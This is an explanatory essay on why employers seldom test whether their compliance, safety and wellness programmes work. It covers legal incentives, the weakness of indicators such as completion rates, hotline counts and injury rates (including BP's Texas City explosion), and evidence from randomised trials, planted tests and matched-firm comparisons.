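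In CIPD's survey of British employers, those with a formal wellbeing strategy were far more likely to evaluate the impact of their efforts than those that dealt with staff case by case. One would expect the opposite if formal structure simply replaced inspection. Meyer and Rowan's defenders could reply that evaluation can become a ceremony that organisations perform because well-run ones are supposed to. That may be correct, but it makes the theory difficult to refute unless someone checks whether the evaluations ever led an employer to change or end a programme.

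### Legal rewards for having a programme

Under the US sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme can reduce a firm's fine by far more than the programme costs. Soltes cites an example by Frank Bowman in which employees of a firm with more than 5,000 staff cause a loss of $10 million. The guidelines would set the fine at $20 million to $40 million, or $4 million to $8 million if the firm had an effective programme. Even at the bottom of each range, the firm saves $16 million, enough to pay for the average multinational's programme for about four years. Companies also use their programmes in their defence against harassment claims.

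The guidelines reserve the discount for effective programmes, but a judge can confirm that a company has a rulebook and training records much more easily than that its programme prevented a bribe. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that little evidence supported the assumption that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. She thought they might largely be window dressing that improves firms' reputations and reduces their liability. Soltes cites a 2002 analysis by Marie McKendall and colleagues that points in the same direction.

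*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues, analysed more than a thousand federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period judges became more likely to mention the anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures that employers had adopted as signs of compliance. Judges also became more likely to defer to these structures, inferring fair treatment from their presence without asking whether they worked. An employer that could win a case by showing that it had a grievance procedure had little legal need to find out whether the procedure helped anyone.

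Companies' response to the reward is clearer in Italy. Under a 2001 law, a company can avoid a charge if it proves that it had an effective compliance system before the offence. According to Soltes, a court first tested this defence in November 2009. By 2006, the Italian internal auditors' association had found that 91 per cent of the firms it sampled had such a programme or were developing one. Nearly all the sampled firms had therefore acted before any court had shown what "effective" would mean.

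A written evaluation can also harm a company. Suppose the scanner company's analysts report in March that the anti-bribery course has no effect, and in June a saleswoman who took the course pays a hospital official. Prosecutors could use the report to argue that managers knew the course was useless. Without the report, managers could point to the 98 per cent of staff who had finished the training. In American lawsuits each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so an injured competitor might obtain the report too. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission such studies to keep them confidential, so others cannot learn from the findings. Van Rooij and Rorie, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggest that authorities reassure companies that measuring outcomes properly will not hurt them.

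The case of Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee, shows how a company can be rewarded for documenting its compliance training. The Justice Department charged Peterson in 2012 over the bribery of a government official. Chen and Soltes report that the prosecution's documents listed seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders he had received on the conduct in question. The department did not prosecute the bank, and observers took this as approval of its programme. Peterson said that he could join a training call, give his name and put the phone aside. He had an obvious interest in blaming the programme, and neither his behaviour nor the list of sessions can settle whether it worked for his colleagues.

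Prosecutors have tried to stop rewarding programmes that exist only on paper. Under principles that the Justice Department revised in 2008, they are supposed to determine whether a company has a mere "paper program". They used that phrase repeatedly that year against Siemens, which paid US authorities $800 million. Since 2004 the sentencing guidelines have also required companies to evaluate their programmes' effectiveness periodically. Chen drafted the first edition of the department's questions about compliance programmes. The current edition still includes the question of whether a programme works in practice, which a company that has never measured anything would struggle to show.

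Lawyers take these questions very seriously. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* refers to the guidance's "talismanic significance". Soltes saw companies turn the 2017 list into a manual, believing that an answer to every question would satisfy prosecutors, and some selected only data that supported their existing practices. A question about effectiveness can therefore defeat its own purpose and produce more paperwork if nobody tests the answer.

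More recent policy gives companies a stronger reason to look for misconduct. Under the Justice Department's policy of March 2026, a company that cooperates and remedies the problem but narrowly misses the conditions for avoiding prosecution can have its fine cut by 50 to 75 per cent, as the National Law Review explains. If an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department, the company has 120 days from the internal report to come forward and remain eligible to avoid prosecution. The department can also pay whistleblowers through an awards scheme that keeps expanding, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026). A company that prefers not to know therefore runs a growing risk that an employee will tell the authorities first.

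Legal leniency for self-reporting rewards a company for finding offences, which is only part of evaluation. A company that discovers and reports a bribe may save a lot of money, but one that finds no bribes and learns that its training has no effect gains no comparable legal benefit and now has an awkward document in its files.

The Justice Department's December 2026 guidance on AI follows the same approach. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page document cites the White House accord's call for rigorous controls to ensure that a company's technology works as planned and that problems come to light quickly. The department also states that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance's questions therefore matter mainly to companies that think they might one day face prosecutors, and prosecutors may never raise those questions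 about a harm that breaks no criminal law.

Fear of lawsuits can explain only part of why organisations do not evaluate their programmes. Many employers do not evaluate their wellness programmes, even though finding that exercise classes do not reduce sick leave would carry little legal risk. The legal explanation is more plausible for programmes on bribery, harassment and safety, where a bad finding could cause a company to lose a lawsuit.

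### Money and skill

Most employers who do not measure blame a lack of resources. About three-quarters did so in the British results that Employee Benefits reported. Worldwide, Buck Consultants found that 68 per cent cited resources and 34 per cent said they did not know how to measure. These figures total 102 per cent, so some employers must have given both reasons.

Firms may well lack the skill to measure their compliance programmes. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services convened a meeting to find measures of compliance programmes in health care, and the group listed more than 550, Chen and Soltes report. Each organisation was supposed to choose the few that suited it, which Chen and Soltes think most firms cannot do. Even an apparently simple number can require statistical work. An increase in hotline calls may mean that misconduct has risen or that staff feel safer about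 calling, and an analyst has to separate the two.

Cost is a less convincing reason not to evaluate at large companies. Citigroup reported in 2015 that it had 26,000 compliance staff, paid $60,000 a year on average, according to Soltes. An evaluation costing $100,000 would add less than a hundredth of one per cent to that annual bill of about $1.6 billion, compared with about 3 per cent for the average multinational. Companies of Citigroup's size can afford to evaluate at least part of a programme if their managers want to know whether it works.

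"Limited resources" is also an easy reason to give. A manager who fears the result, or has never thought about it, can give it without embarrassment. Offering companies free help would show how much cost matters, and there is a little evidence on this. Van Rooij and Rorie encourage companies to work with academic researchers, who have the necessary training, but say that researchers struggle to reach the people in companies who know about misconduct. They mention companies' concerns about confidentiality and liability, which a lower price would not remove.

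Buck's later results suggest that employers can find the resources to measure when they choose to. Xerox's *Employers Worldwide Step Up Investments in Workers' Wellness* reports that 52 per cent of employers measured outcomes in 2014, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Budgets and skills are unlikely to have improved that much in two years, although a different mix of respondents could explain some of the rise. In the United States, 59 per cent of employers still did not know whether their programme affected the growth of health-care costs, even though controlling that growth was their main aim.

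### When not measuring is reasonable

Many decisions not to evaluate are sensible. If a programme costs 20,000 a year and the company is 80 per cent sure that it works, a perfect evaluation is worth 4,000 a year, and few competent evaluators would work for that. A small firm that sends its staff on a half-day first-aid course should probably do so without evaluating the course.

Some measures are plainly useful. A guard over a saw blade keeps fingers away from it, and a factory owner would learn little from removing half the guards to compare injuries. The case for skipping evaluation is weaker for an anti-bribery course, which has to change what people know and then how they behave under pressure when no one is watching. Managers may feel equally sure that both measures work, so their confidence is a poor guide to which ones need testing.

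An organisation can sometimes rely on evidence from elsewhere instead of producing its own. Pritchett, whose model explains why people avoid rigorous evaluation, nonetheless objects in *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice* (2023) to collecting only the estimates that pass a threshold of rigour and using their average to guide decisions across very different countries. The same caution applies to companies. A training course that reduced injuries in a Norwegian shipyard may do nothing in a warehouse with high staff turnover, and a manager who knows the warehouse may be a better guide to this than a review of published trials.

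Citing Chris Blattman, the PSD Blog suggested that simple monitoring without randomisation, which is cheaper, might also suffice in some circumstances, though it leaves more doubt about the result. The blog post *If you think evaluation is expensive, try ignorance* accepts that one could in principle spend too much on evaluation, but argues that fifty years of aid have produced pitifully little evidence about what works. Both points can be right, because a sector can have too few good evaluations overall while many of its programmes are too small to justify one.

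Where the law requires a programme, the company cannot end it whatever an evaluation finds. The formula above then gives the evaluation a value of zero, because it counts only the money saved by stopping the programme. The company can still choose how to run the programme. If the law requires annual safety training but leaves the content open, the company could give half its sites a practical exercise and the other half the usual slides, then compare how staff behave.

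## Why common indicators mislead

A company can measure its programme and still learn very little about it. Some popular indicators look much the same whether or not the programme works, and others depend on so few events that most of their movement is due to chance. Many companies seem to suspect this. Chen and Soltes cite a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade publication Compliance Week in which 70 per cent of firms tried to measure their compliance programme's effectiveness, but only a third of those were confident that they used the right measures.

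### Counts of compliance activity

The same survey suggests that firms most often judge training by its completion rate, and call it effective if perhaps 90 or 95 per cent of staff finish. A useless course can reach 95 per cent as easily as a good one. Chen and Soltes propose testing staff before and after the course. If the average score rises only from 84 to 85 out of 100, staff already knew the rules and the course taught them almost nothing. Even a large rise would not show that staff behave differently, so Chen and Soltes also want firms to check whether trained staff break fewer rules, after allowing for other influences.

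Many companies ask employees to sign a statement that they have read and understood the code of conduct, then cite the signatures as evidence that the code works. A signature can give the company legal grounds to dismiss someone who breaks a rule, but it is weak evidence that the code works. People often sign without reading the code, and those who do read it may find it too legalistic to follow, or may know that colleagues ignore it.

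Companies also list the employees they have punished, to show that they hold people to account. Five punishments may mean that five people broke the rules, or that fifty did and forty-five went unpunished. Judging the list requires the total number of offenders, which a company can't simply look up because it knows only about those it has caught. Chen and Soltes have also seen firms punish junior staff while protecting senior executives and high earners.

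A rise in hotline calls is ambiguous because the count depends on two quantities:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that someone reports

Suppose the scanner company has 100 improper payments a year and staff report 10 per cent of them, so it receives 10 reports. The next year it receives 20 reports. Improper payments may have doubled to 200 with the same share reported, or they may have fallen to 80 while the share reported rose to 25 per cent because staff now trust the hotline. In the second case, the company has improved in both respects, but the number of reports is the same as in the first.

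The law firm Morgan Lewis advises in *How to Progress Compliance Plans From Paper to Practice* (2023) that a strong communications campaign can often address low reporting numbers. This may be good advice, since more reports give a company more chances to stop misconduct. But a campaign changes the share of incidents that staff report, so the company can no longer compare its count with the previous year's. Morgan Lewis also recommends looking at how many reports investigators substantiate and which countries and business units the reports come from, and this helps somewhat. Chen and Soltes suggest a statistical model that holds constant the number of potential callers, how well the hotline operates and how comfortable staff feel about using it.

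Companies usually use surveys to learn how comfortable staff feel, but the results can be biased because employees who have seen misconduct may not respond, to avoid exposing colleagues. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees have seen a bribe, and 20 per cent of them respond, compared with 50 per cent of the other 800. The company receives 40 answers from witnesses and 400 from everyone else, and concludes that about 9 per cent of staff have seen a bribe when the true figure is 20 per cent. In an interview with the business-ethics organisation Ethisphere, Chen described reports in which consultants drew conclusions about a company's culture from some 200 responses without disclosing whether the company had 300 employees or 200,000.

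Habit helps keep these indicators in use. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights writes that compliance staff learn from the start of their careers to report hotline calls and completion rates to senior leaders.

### Months without an accident

Counting the harm itself avoids some of these problems, but serious accidents are rare, and a short record of rare events contains little information. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how little. Suppose accidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per month. The chance of no accident in n months is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

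e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 24 months without an accident, a manager can be 95 per cent confident only that the underlying accident rate is no higher than 3 ÷ 24 = 0.125 a month, or 1.5 a year.

A clean accident record is some evidence that a site is safe. A site that averages one accident a year has a 14 per cent chance of two clean years, while a site that averages one in ten years has an 82 per cent chance, so two clean years are about six times as likely at the safer site. But they hardly distinguish a site that averages one accident in ten years from one that averages one in fifty, which has a 96 per cent chance of two clean years. For a disaster such as a refinery explosion, the difference between those two lower rates may be what matters.

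Detecting an improvement takes even longer. Suppose a site has two incidents a year and introduces a programme that really does halve them. Its managers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change (80 per cent "power"), and accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a change when there was none. If they observe the site for T years before and T years after, they need approximately:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (rate before + rate after) ÷ (rate before − rate after)²

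T = 7.84 × (2 + 1) ÷ (2 − 1)² ≈ 23.5 years

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the required power. The sum of the two rates appears because random counts vary more when the average is higher. The managers would need about 23 and a half years of records before the programme and as many after it, by which time the site would probably have different equipment, staff and products. For a halving, the formula reduces to about 47 divided by the initial number of incidents a year:

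| Incidents a year before the programme | Years needed before, and again after, to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 470 |
| 2 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.9 |

A manager might compare the few incidents in the two years before a programme with those in the two years after it. If the programme had halved the incidents, an exact test on such small counts would detect the change only about one time in twenty. Even if nothing had changed, there would be a 40 per cent chance of fewer incidents in one year than in the year before, and a manager who had just introduced a programme would be tempted to take the credit.

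Pooling sites helps a great deal. Twenty similar sites with two incidents each would need a little over a year of data both before and after, although the comparison would still not show what else had changed. Pooling helps much less with disasters. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its refineries explode less than once in 1,000 years of operation, a company with five refineries would need to run them all for 600 years without an explosion, a total of 3,000 years of operation. Companies therefore look for more frequent events to count, and most count injuries.

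### What the injury rate measures

The usual measure of workplace safety in the United States is the total recordable incident rate. This is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked, or roughly the number of cases a year per 100 full-time workers. A case is recordable if, for example, it requires more than first aid or keeps someone off work. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, judge managers and track the effect of safety initiatives.

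Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is precise enough to measure safety performance. They treated injuries as rare random events and calculated how widely the rate would vary by chance. In one example, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours reports a rate of 1.4, and a larger one with 24 injuries in 6 million hours reports 0.8. Chance could easily account for this nearly twofold difference, because the 95 per cent range is 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. To report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

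The team then tested the rate on monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction organisations, some of which built power lines or oil and gas facilities. For each organisation, they fitted a statistical model to past rates and used simulation to check how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate was random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well. They found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. They advised companies against using the rate to compare contractors or teams, or to measure the effect of a safety initiative.

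The description of the data contains at least one serious error. Hallowell and colleagues give the total as 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years (17 years elsewhere in the same document), which would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten organisations. They most likely wrote "trillion" for "billion". The error does not affect the calculation of the ranges, because that follows from the rarity of injuries and anyone can repeat it. The percentages from the company records call for more caution.

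Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths, and they think the two follow different patterns because they have different causes. That is plausible, but failing to detect a link doesn't show that none exists. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and the small numbers that make the injury rate unreliable also make a moderate link with deaths hard to detect. Bias is also possible, because members of the alliance that supplied the data also funded the research, and a contractor with a poor injury rate might welcome its conclusion. But Hallowell had used the injury rate as a measure of safety in several earlier studies, so the result also counts against his own work.

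Defenders of the rate point to its uniformity. Construction Management's *Have we been measuring safety all wrong* observes that no other safety measure is as standardised or widespread, and that any replacement would need a consistent method to allow fair comparison between firms. This uniformity helps when comparing whole industries over long periods, a use that Hallowell and colleagues accept, but it does little to help a client choose between two contractors whose rates differ by chance. The Safety Mag's opinion piece *Three key problems with that one safety metric* argues that companies could keep the rate in internal reports but should not base any important decision on it.

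### Texas City

Even a precise injury rate can mislead a company that uses it as evidence about a different harm. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid stood 158 feet high in the tower sixteen minutes before the explosions, while the control system indicated 7.9 feet. Relief valves then opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

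BP's senior managers also had a misleading indicator. On the board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an eleven-member outside panel, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) studied all five of the company's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one person at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, excess pressure and corrosion that can lead to an explosion.

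Before the accident, BP had measured process safety mainly by injury rates. Those rates had improved, and the panel thought BP's system for personal safety was relatively effective. BP took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and the panel said this gave it a "false sense of confidence". Handrails, gloves and careful driving reduce injuries, but they do not affect whether a level gauge works or a relief valve opens safely.

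The Baker Panel found that BP also tracked some figures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Incidents at BP's site in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 had already revealed many of the same weaknesses. The panel also thought that BP's system probably led staff to report too few incidents and near misses, so managers would have had incomplete information even if they had examined the right figures.

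The panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates, as BP did. So did the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which the Chemical Safety Board criticised for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. CBS News quotes the board's view that this had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic incidents.

The case shows that a company can improve an outcome it measures and become more confident about a danger that the outcome does not reflect. It does not prove that a better indicator would have prevented the explosion. BP had told the panel not to look for the accident's causes, and the board, after its own investigation, also blamed years of cost-cutting.

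### Audits of paperwork

An audit should correct this kind of mistake, because auditors can visit a site and inspect the equipment. BP audited its refineries, but the Baker Panel was concerned that the audits concentrated on compliance and on verifying that the required management systems were in place. BP also needed to know whether those systems worked.

*Audit masquerade*, a 2024 paper by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, contrasts the comfort that audits provide with the treatment of serious safety problems. A podcast episode about the paper discusses whether audits examine hazardous daily work or mostly generate paperwork at its expense. According to Peter Bateman of the safety magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson's answer was that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster, and did more to comfort managers than to identify serious problems.

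An audit can reassure managers without making a site safer. Suppose a refinery has not tested a critical alarm for two years. The auditor notices that the test register has no column for a supervisor's signature and asks for one. The site redesigns the form within a week and reports that it has closed 100 per cent of its audit findings. The alarm may still not work, but a company that counts completed audits and closed findings would record a success, and managers who read the figure would feel safer than before.

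*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) describes several ways audits of safety systems fail. Organisations produce paperwork only for the audit, pursue a high score instead of a safe workplace, confuse the audit's criteria or leave workers out. Some auditors also lack skill or independence. The paper concludes that auditing has become a ritual, much as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict.

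Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that researchers have rarely studied how well safety audits perform, even though organisations depend on them. Accident reports are a biased source of evidence on audits. Investigators examine the audits that came before a disaster, already knowing what the auditors should have found, and have no reason to examine an audit that led a company to replace a corroded pipe that would otherwise have burst.

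### When activity measures are useful

Activity measures do show whether a company is carrying out its programme, and they are most useful when the figure is low. If only 40 per cent of sales staff have taken the anti-bribery course, it cannot have taught the other 60 per cent anything, and no trial is needed to establish that. A completion rate of 98 per cent rules out low completion as the reason for a programme's failure, but it does not rule out any other reason.

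Activity measures also help to interpret an effectiveness evaluation. Suppose the course made no difference in a trial to how staff respond to a request for a bribe. If nearly everyone attended, the company should change the course or drop it. If only a third attended, the trial is weak evidence about the course, and the company should first raise attendance. Chen and Soltes accept that completion rates may be worth tracking for purposes other than measuring effectiveness.

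Counting a safety activity is reasonable when good evidence already shows that it prevents harm. A factory owner who knows that guards prevent saw injuries will learn more from counting the saws that have guards than from waiting for an injury. Counting guards in place is better than counting guards bought, because workers may have removed some.

An activity measure can be more useful than an outcome measure. BP's injury rate was an outcome measure, but it counted injuries such as sprained ankles and was a poor guide to the risk of a refinery explosion. The Baker Panel found that BP's system did not ensure that its refineries met the company's own standards on time for equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. The number of overdue inspections is an activity measure, and it would have been a better guide to the risk of an explosion. The Construction Safety Research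 Alliance, which published the injury-rate study, has since proposed a similar kind of measure, based on assessing the controls on high-energy hazards.

An indicator such as the number of overdue inspections becomes less reliable once managers' pay depends on it. A refinery manager with a bonus for clearing the backlog can have inspectors spend ten minutes on each item instead of an hour, which clears the backlog but leaves corrosion unrepaired. A company can guard against this by having someone re-inspect a random sample, or by planting a known fault to see whether the inspectors find it.

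## Methods that show whether a programme works

A randomised trial uses people left out of a programme by chance to estimate how much harm would have happened without it. Without a trial, evaluators fall back on people who chose not to join, or on similar firms that lack the programme. A planted test shows only how staff and controls respond to a known case.

### Randomised trials

When evaluators assign a programme at random, the people who get it and those who do not should be alike on average in age, health and motivation, and in ways nobody has measured. If the groups are large and later differ by more than chance would explain, the programme is the likely cause.

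In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif describe a trial they ran at the University of Illinois. In 2016 they invited 12,459 of the university's employees, and 4,834 enrolled by completing a survey. They randomly selected 3,300 of those enrolled to have access to a new wellness programme and used the other 1,534 as a control group. The programme ran for two years and offered a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and classes on subjects such as weight, chronic disease and fitness. Staff could earn cash rewards and take paid time off to attend. In the first year, 56 per cent of those with access completed the screening and questionnaire.

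After a year, Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on only 2 of 42 outcomes. Staff with access to the programme were more likely than the control group to have ever had a health screening and to believe that management gave priority to health and safety, although the effect on that belief later faded. The researchers detected no effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotions or gym visits. Over 30 months, after they capped the most extreme bills, medical spending averaged $5.70 a month more for staff with access than for the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $33.80 less to $45.10 more.

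The same data reveal what an employer without a control group would have concluded. That employer would compare staff who took part with staff who could have but did not. Jones and colleagues made this comparison too, and set it beside the trial's own estimate for those who took part:

effect on participants = difference between the two whole groups ÷ share who took part

The trial's estimate scales up a difference between groups that chance created, so it does not depend on who chose to join.

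| First-year outcome | Trial estimate (95% range) | Participants compared with non-participants | Same comparison, adjusted for known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $52 more ($64 less to $169 more) | $137 less | $104 less |
| Share who left their job | 2.3 points lower (5.6 lower to 1.0 higher) | 8.0 points lower | 6.3 points lower |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 0.8 more (0.5 fewer to 2.0 more) | 3.5 more | 2.2 more |

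An employer who simply compared participants with non-participants would have credited the programme with lower medical costs, better retention and more exercise. The trial supports none of these claims. Participants' medical costs were already $115 a month lower than non-participants' in the 13 months before the programme began. This is selection bias, a difference caused by who joins rather than by what the programme does. Even with extensive personnel, medical and survey data, the researchers could adjust for only part of it.

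The trial is better evidence against large savings than against small ones. In its first year, the programme cost about $152 for each person with access, not counting paid time off. The 95 per cent range for its effect on medical spending that year, again with extreme bills capped, ran from $21 a month less to $55 more. The central estimate was a small increase in spending, but a saving of $21 a month is $252 a year, so the programme could have paid for itself. The result does rule out the saving of $3.27 in medical costs per dollar spent that Baicker, Cutler and Song reported in a widely cited 2010 review. Jones and colleagues calculate that their results exclude 84 per cent of 112 earlier estimates for medical spending and absence.

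Harvard Gazette's *Workplace wellness programs yield unimpressive results in short term* (2019) notes that much of the research in Song and Baicker's earlier review lacked a robust control group. They later ran a trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse shops, in which they randomised whole worksites, which accounts for colleagues influencing one another.

Song and Baicker published the first results in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019). Dietitians taught eight modules on nutrition, exercise, stress and related topics at 20 worksites with 4,037 employees, while 140 other worksites with 28,937 employees had no programme. After 18 months, 69.8 per cent of the staff surveyed at programme sites said they exercised regularly, against 61.9 per cent at comparison sites, an adjusted difference of 8.3 points (95 per cent confidence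 interval 3.9 to 12.8). The share who said they actively managed their weight was 13.6 points higher (7.1 to 20.2). But they found no significant effect on any of 10 clinical measures, such as blood pressure and body mass index, or on medical spending, absence, job tenure or performance.

Staff may have exercised more, but not enough to change their blood pressure within 18 months, or they may have given the answer they thought the dietitians wanted. In either case, an employer that judged the programme by questionnaire would have recorded a success. Fewer than half of the staff took part in the surveys and screenings.

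At the three-year follow-up, Song and Baicker compared 25 worksites that had received the programme with 135 that had not, and again found no significant difference in health outcomes, health-care spending or retention (MedCity News, 2021). More employees at the programme worksites still reported healthier behaviour, according to BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021), but those with three years of exposure reported no more improvement than those with 18 months (MedCity News, 2021).

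Phishing training is closer to compliance than wellness is, because many employers require it. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large health-care organisation. For eight months, the organisation sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. Employees were randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, whose content and style varied by group. In the control group, the link led to an error page.

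Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent range of 5.0 to 13.7 per cent. The training therefore reduced clicking, but probably not by enough to stop an attacker. If 10 per cent of untrained staff and 8.3 per cent of trained staff click, and each person decides independently, an attacker who emails 100 people in either group has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one click.

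The trial would have been hard to interpret without its control group, because some emails were far more tempting than others. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. A company that trained nobody, but sent the holiday message in January and the password message in August, would see clicks fall by 94 per cent.

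In the phishing study by Ho and colleagues, only staff who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw any training, and more than half of those sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking in later simulations than staff who left theirs unfinished. Selection bias could explain this, because finishing was not randomly assigned. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because finishing a static page of advice brought no such improvement, but they leave the question open. The people who finished each format may also differ, because the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, while the static page needed only a click at the bottom.

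The annual security course was harder to assess because every employee had to take it. Ho and colleagues compared staff who had taken it recently with those who had taken it many months earlier, and found no significant difference in how often they clicked on phishing links. Earlier research suggests that such lessons fade within months, so recent participants should have done better if the course worked. If the lessons did not fade, an effective course could produce the same result.

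### Planted and covert tests

The fake emails at UC San Diego Health were planted tests, meaning known cases that someone puts into a system to see how people or controls respond. A company can calculate the share of fake phishing emails that succeeded because it knows how many it sent, whereas it rarely knows how many real ones its staff received and ignored.

Planted cases can also measure how much concealed misconduct a company's checks find:

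detection rate = planted cases caught ÷ planted cases

estimated real cases = real cases caught ÷ detection rate

Suppose the scanner company's auditors slip 50 fake commission claims, each at twice the usual rate, into the payment system over a year. Finance clerks stop 20 of them, a detection rate of 40 per cent. If the clerks also stopped 12 real claims of this kind, the company probably received about 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 and paid 18 of them. With only 50 planted cases, the true detection rate could be from 26 to 55 per cent, so the company could have received between about 22 and 45 real claims. That range would be wider if it allowed for chance in how many real claims the clerks caught.

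In a field study published in 2020, Soltes covertly tested the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about possible misconduct. He met obstacles to reporting, such as disconnected phone lines, at about a fifth of the companies. A compliance review that only checked whether the company's policy mentioned a hotline would have missed these obstacles. Such tests do not show whether employees would dare to use the hotline or whether the company would act on a report about a senior executive.

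A detection rate measured with planted cases applies only to similar cases. A sales agent who wants to hide a bribe may spread it over several ordinary commissions, and clerks who stop crude fakes could miss all of them. Test designers therefore need to know how offenders behave and to vary the cases. They also need to keep the dates secret, because staff who expect a test may be unusually careful. A detection rate also does not measure how many people the checks deter.

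Covert tests can strain relations with staff. Ho and colleagues cite research in which phishing exercises increased employees' stress, although employees in other studies viewed the exercises favourably. UC San Diego Health told its staff that exercises were taking place, but not when, and assured them that their results would not affect their employment.

### Comparing those who join with those who do not

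When participation is not randomly assigned, the direction of selection bias is hard to predict. In Illinois, participants had lower medical bills beforehand, which would make a programme look better than it was. But staff who completed an autumn class had previously taken 0.7 more days of sick leave a year than those who did not, so comparing absence alone could have made the same programme look harmful.

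In a 2024 study of workplace mental health programmes in Britain, William Fleming used survey answers from 46,336 workers in 233 organisations to compare people who had taken part in activities such as resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps with people who had not. Participants were no better off across several measures of wellbeing. The programmes may have had no effect, or people under strain may have been more likely to join and the programmes may have brought them up to their colleagues' level.

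A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, because it does not record how participants felt before they joined. The large sample makes the estimated difference between the groups more precise, but it does not make the groups more alike.

Comparing users with non-users can still count against strong claims. If a provider promises that its app transforms wellbeing, and users report no better wellbeing than their colleagues, the promise can be true only if the users started out much worse off. An employer could check this by asking staff about their wellbeing before offering the app. Comparing users with staff on a waiting list would be better still, because those staff also wanted to use the app.

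### Before and after, with matched firms

A before-and-after study compares participants only with their earlier selves, so changes with other causes can look like effects of the programme. *Occupational life-style programme over 12 months and changes of metabolic risk profile* followed oil refinery workers but had no control group. Its authors acknowledge that they cannot draw causal conclusions, but then describe the changes as "certainly" the result of new habits. They are also convinced that the programme, at about €300 per person, is cost-effective, although they did no systematic cost analysis.

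*Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* reports that health-care staff in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and became fitter over a 90-day programme, and calls for larger trials to confirm the result.

Timing alone can produce an improvement. Companies often start a safety programme after a bad year, and the next year is usually better because part of the bad year was bad luck. Evaluators can reduce this problem by finding firms of the same size and industry with a similar injury record but no programme, and following both groups over the same period:

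effect = change at firms with the programme − change at matched firms

Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 5.0 to 3.5 at plants that adopt a safety standard, and from 5.0 to 4.2 at matched plants that do not. The estimated effect is −1.5 − (−0.8) = −0.7, a reduction of about 17 per cent from the 4.2 that the adopters would otherwise have had. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would have shown a 30 per cent reduction.

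In a 2024 study, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records with injury data from American workplaces to estimate the effect of OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Companies earned certification by passing an outside audit. Certified workplaces tended to be safer even before certification. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent.

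That is a substantial benefit from a standard that relies heavily on procedures and audits, and it is evidence against the view that such systems are always ceremonial. But it is less secure than a trial result. A new plant manager might both seek certification and repair dangerous machines, and matching workplaces on past injuries would not account for this. The estimate would also be too low if certified workplaces record injuries more fully, and too high if their managers discourage reports to protect the certificate.

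### Whether results from elsewhere apply

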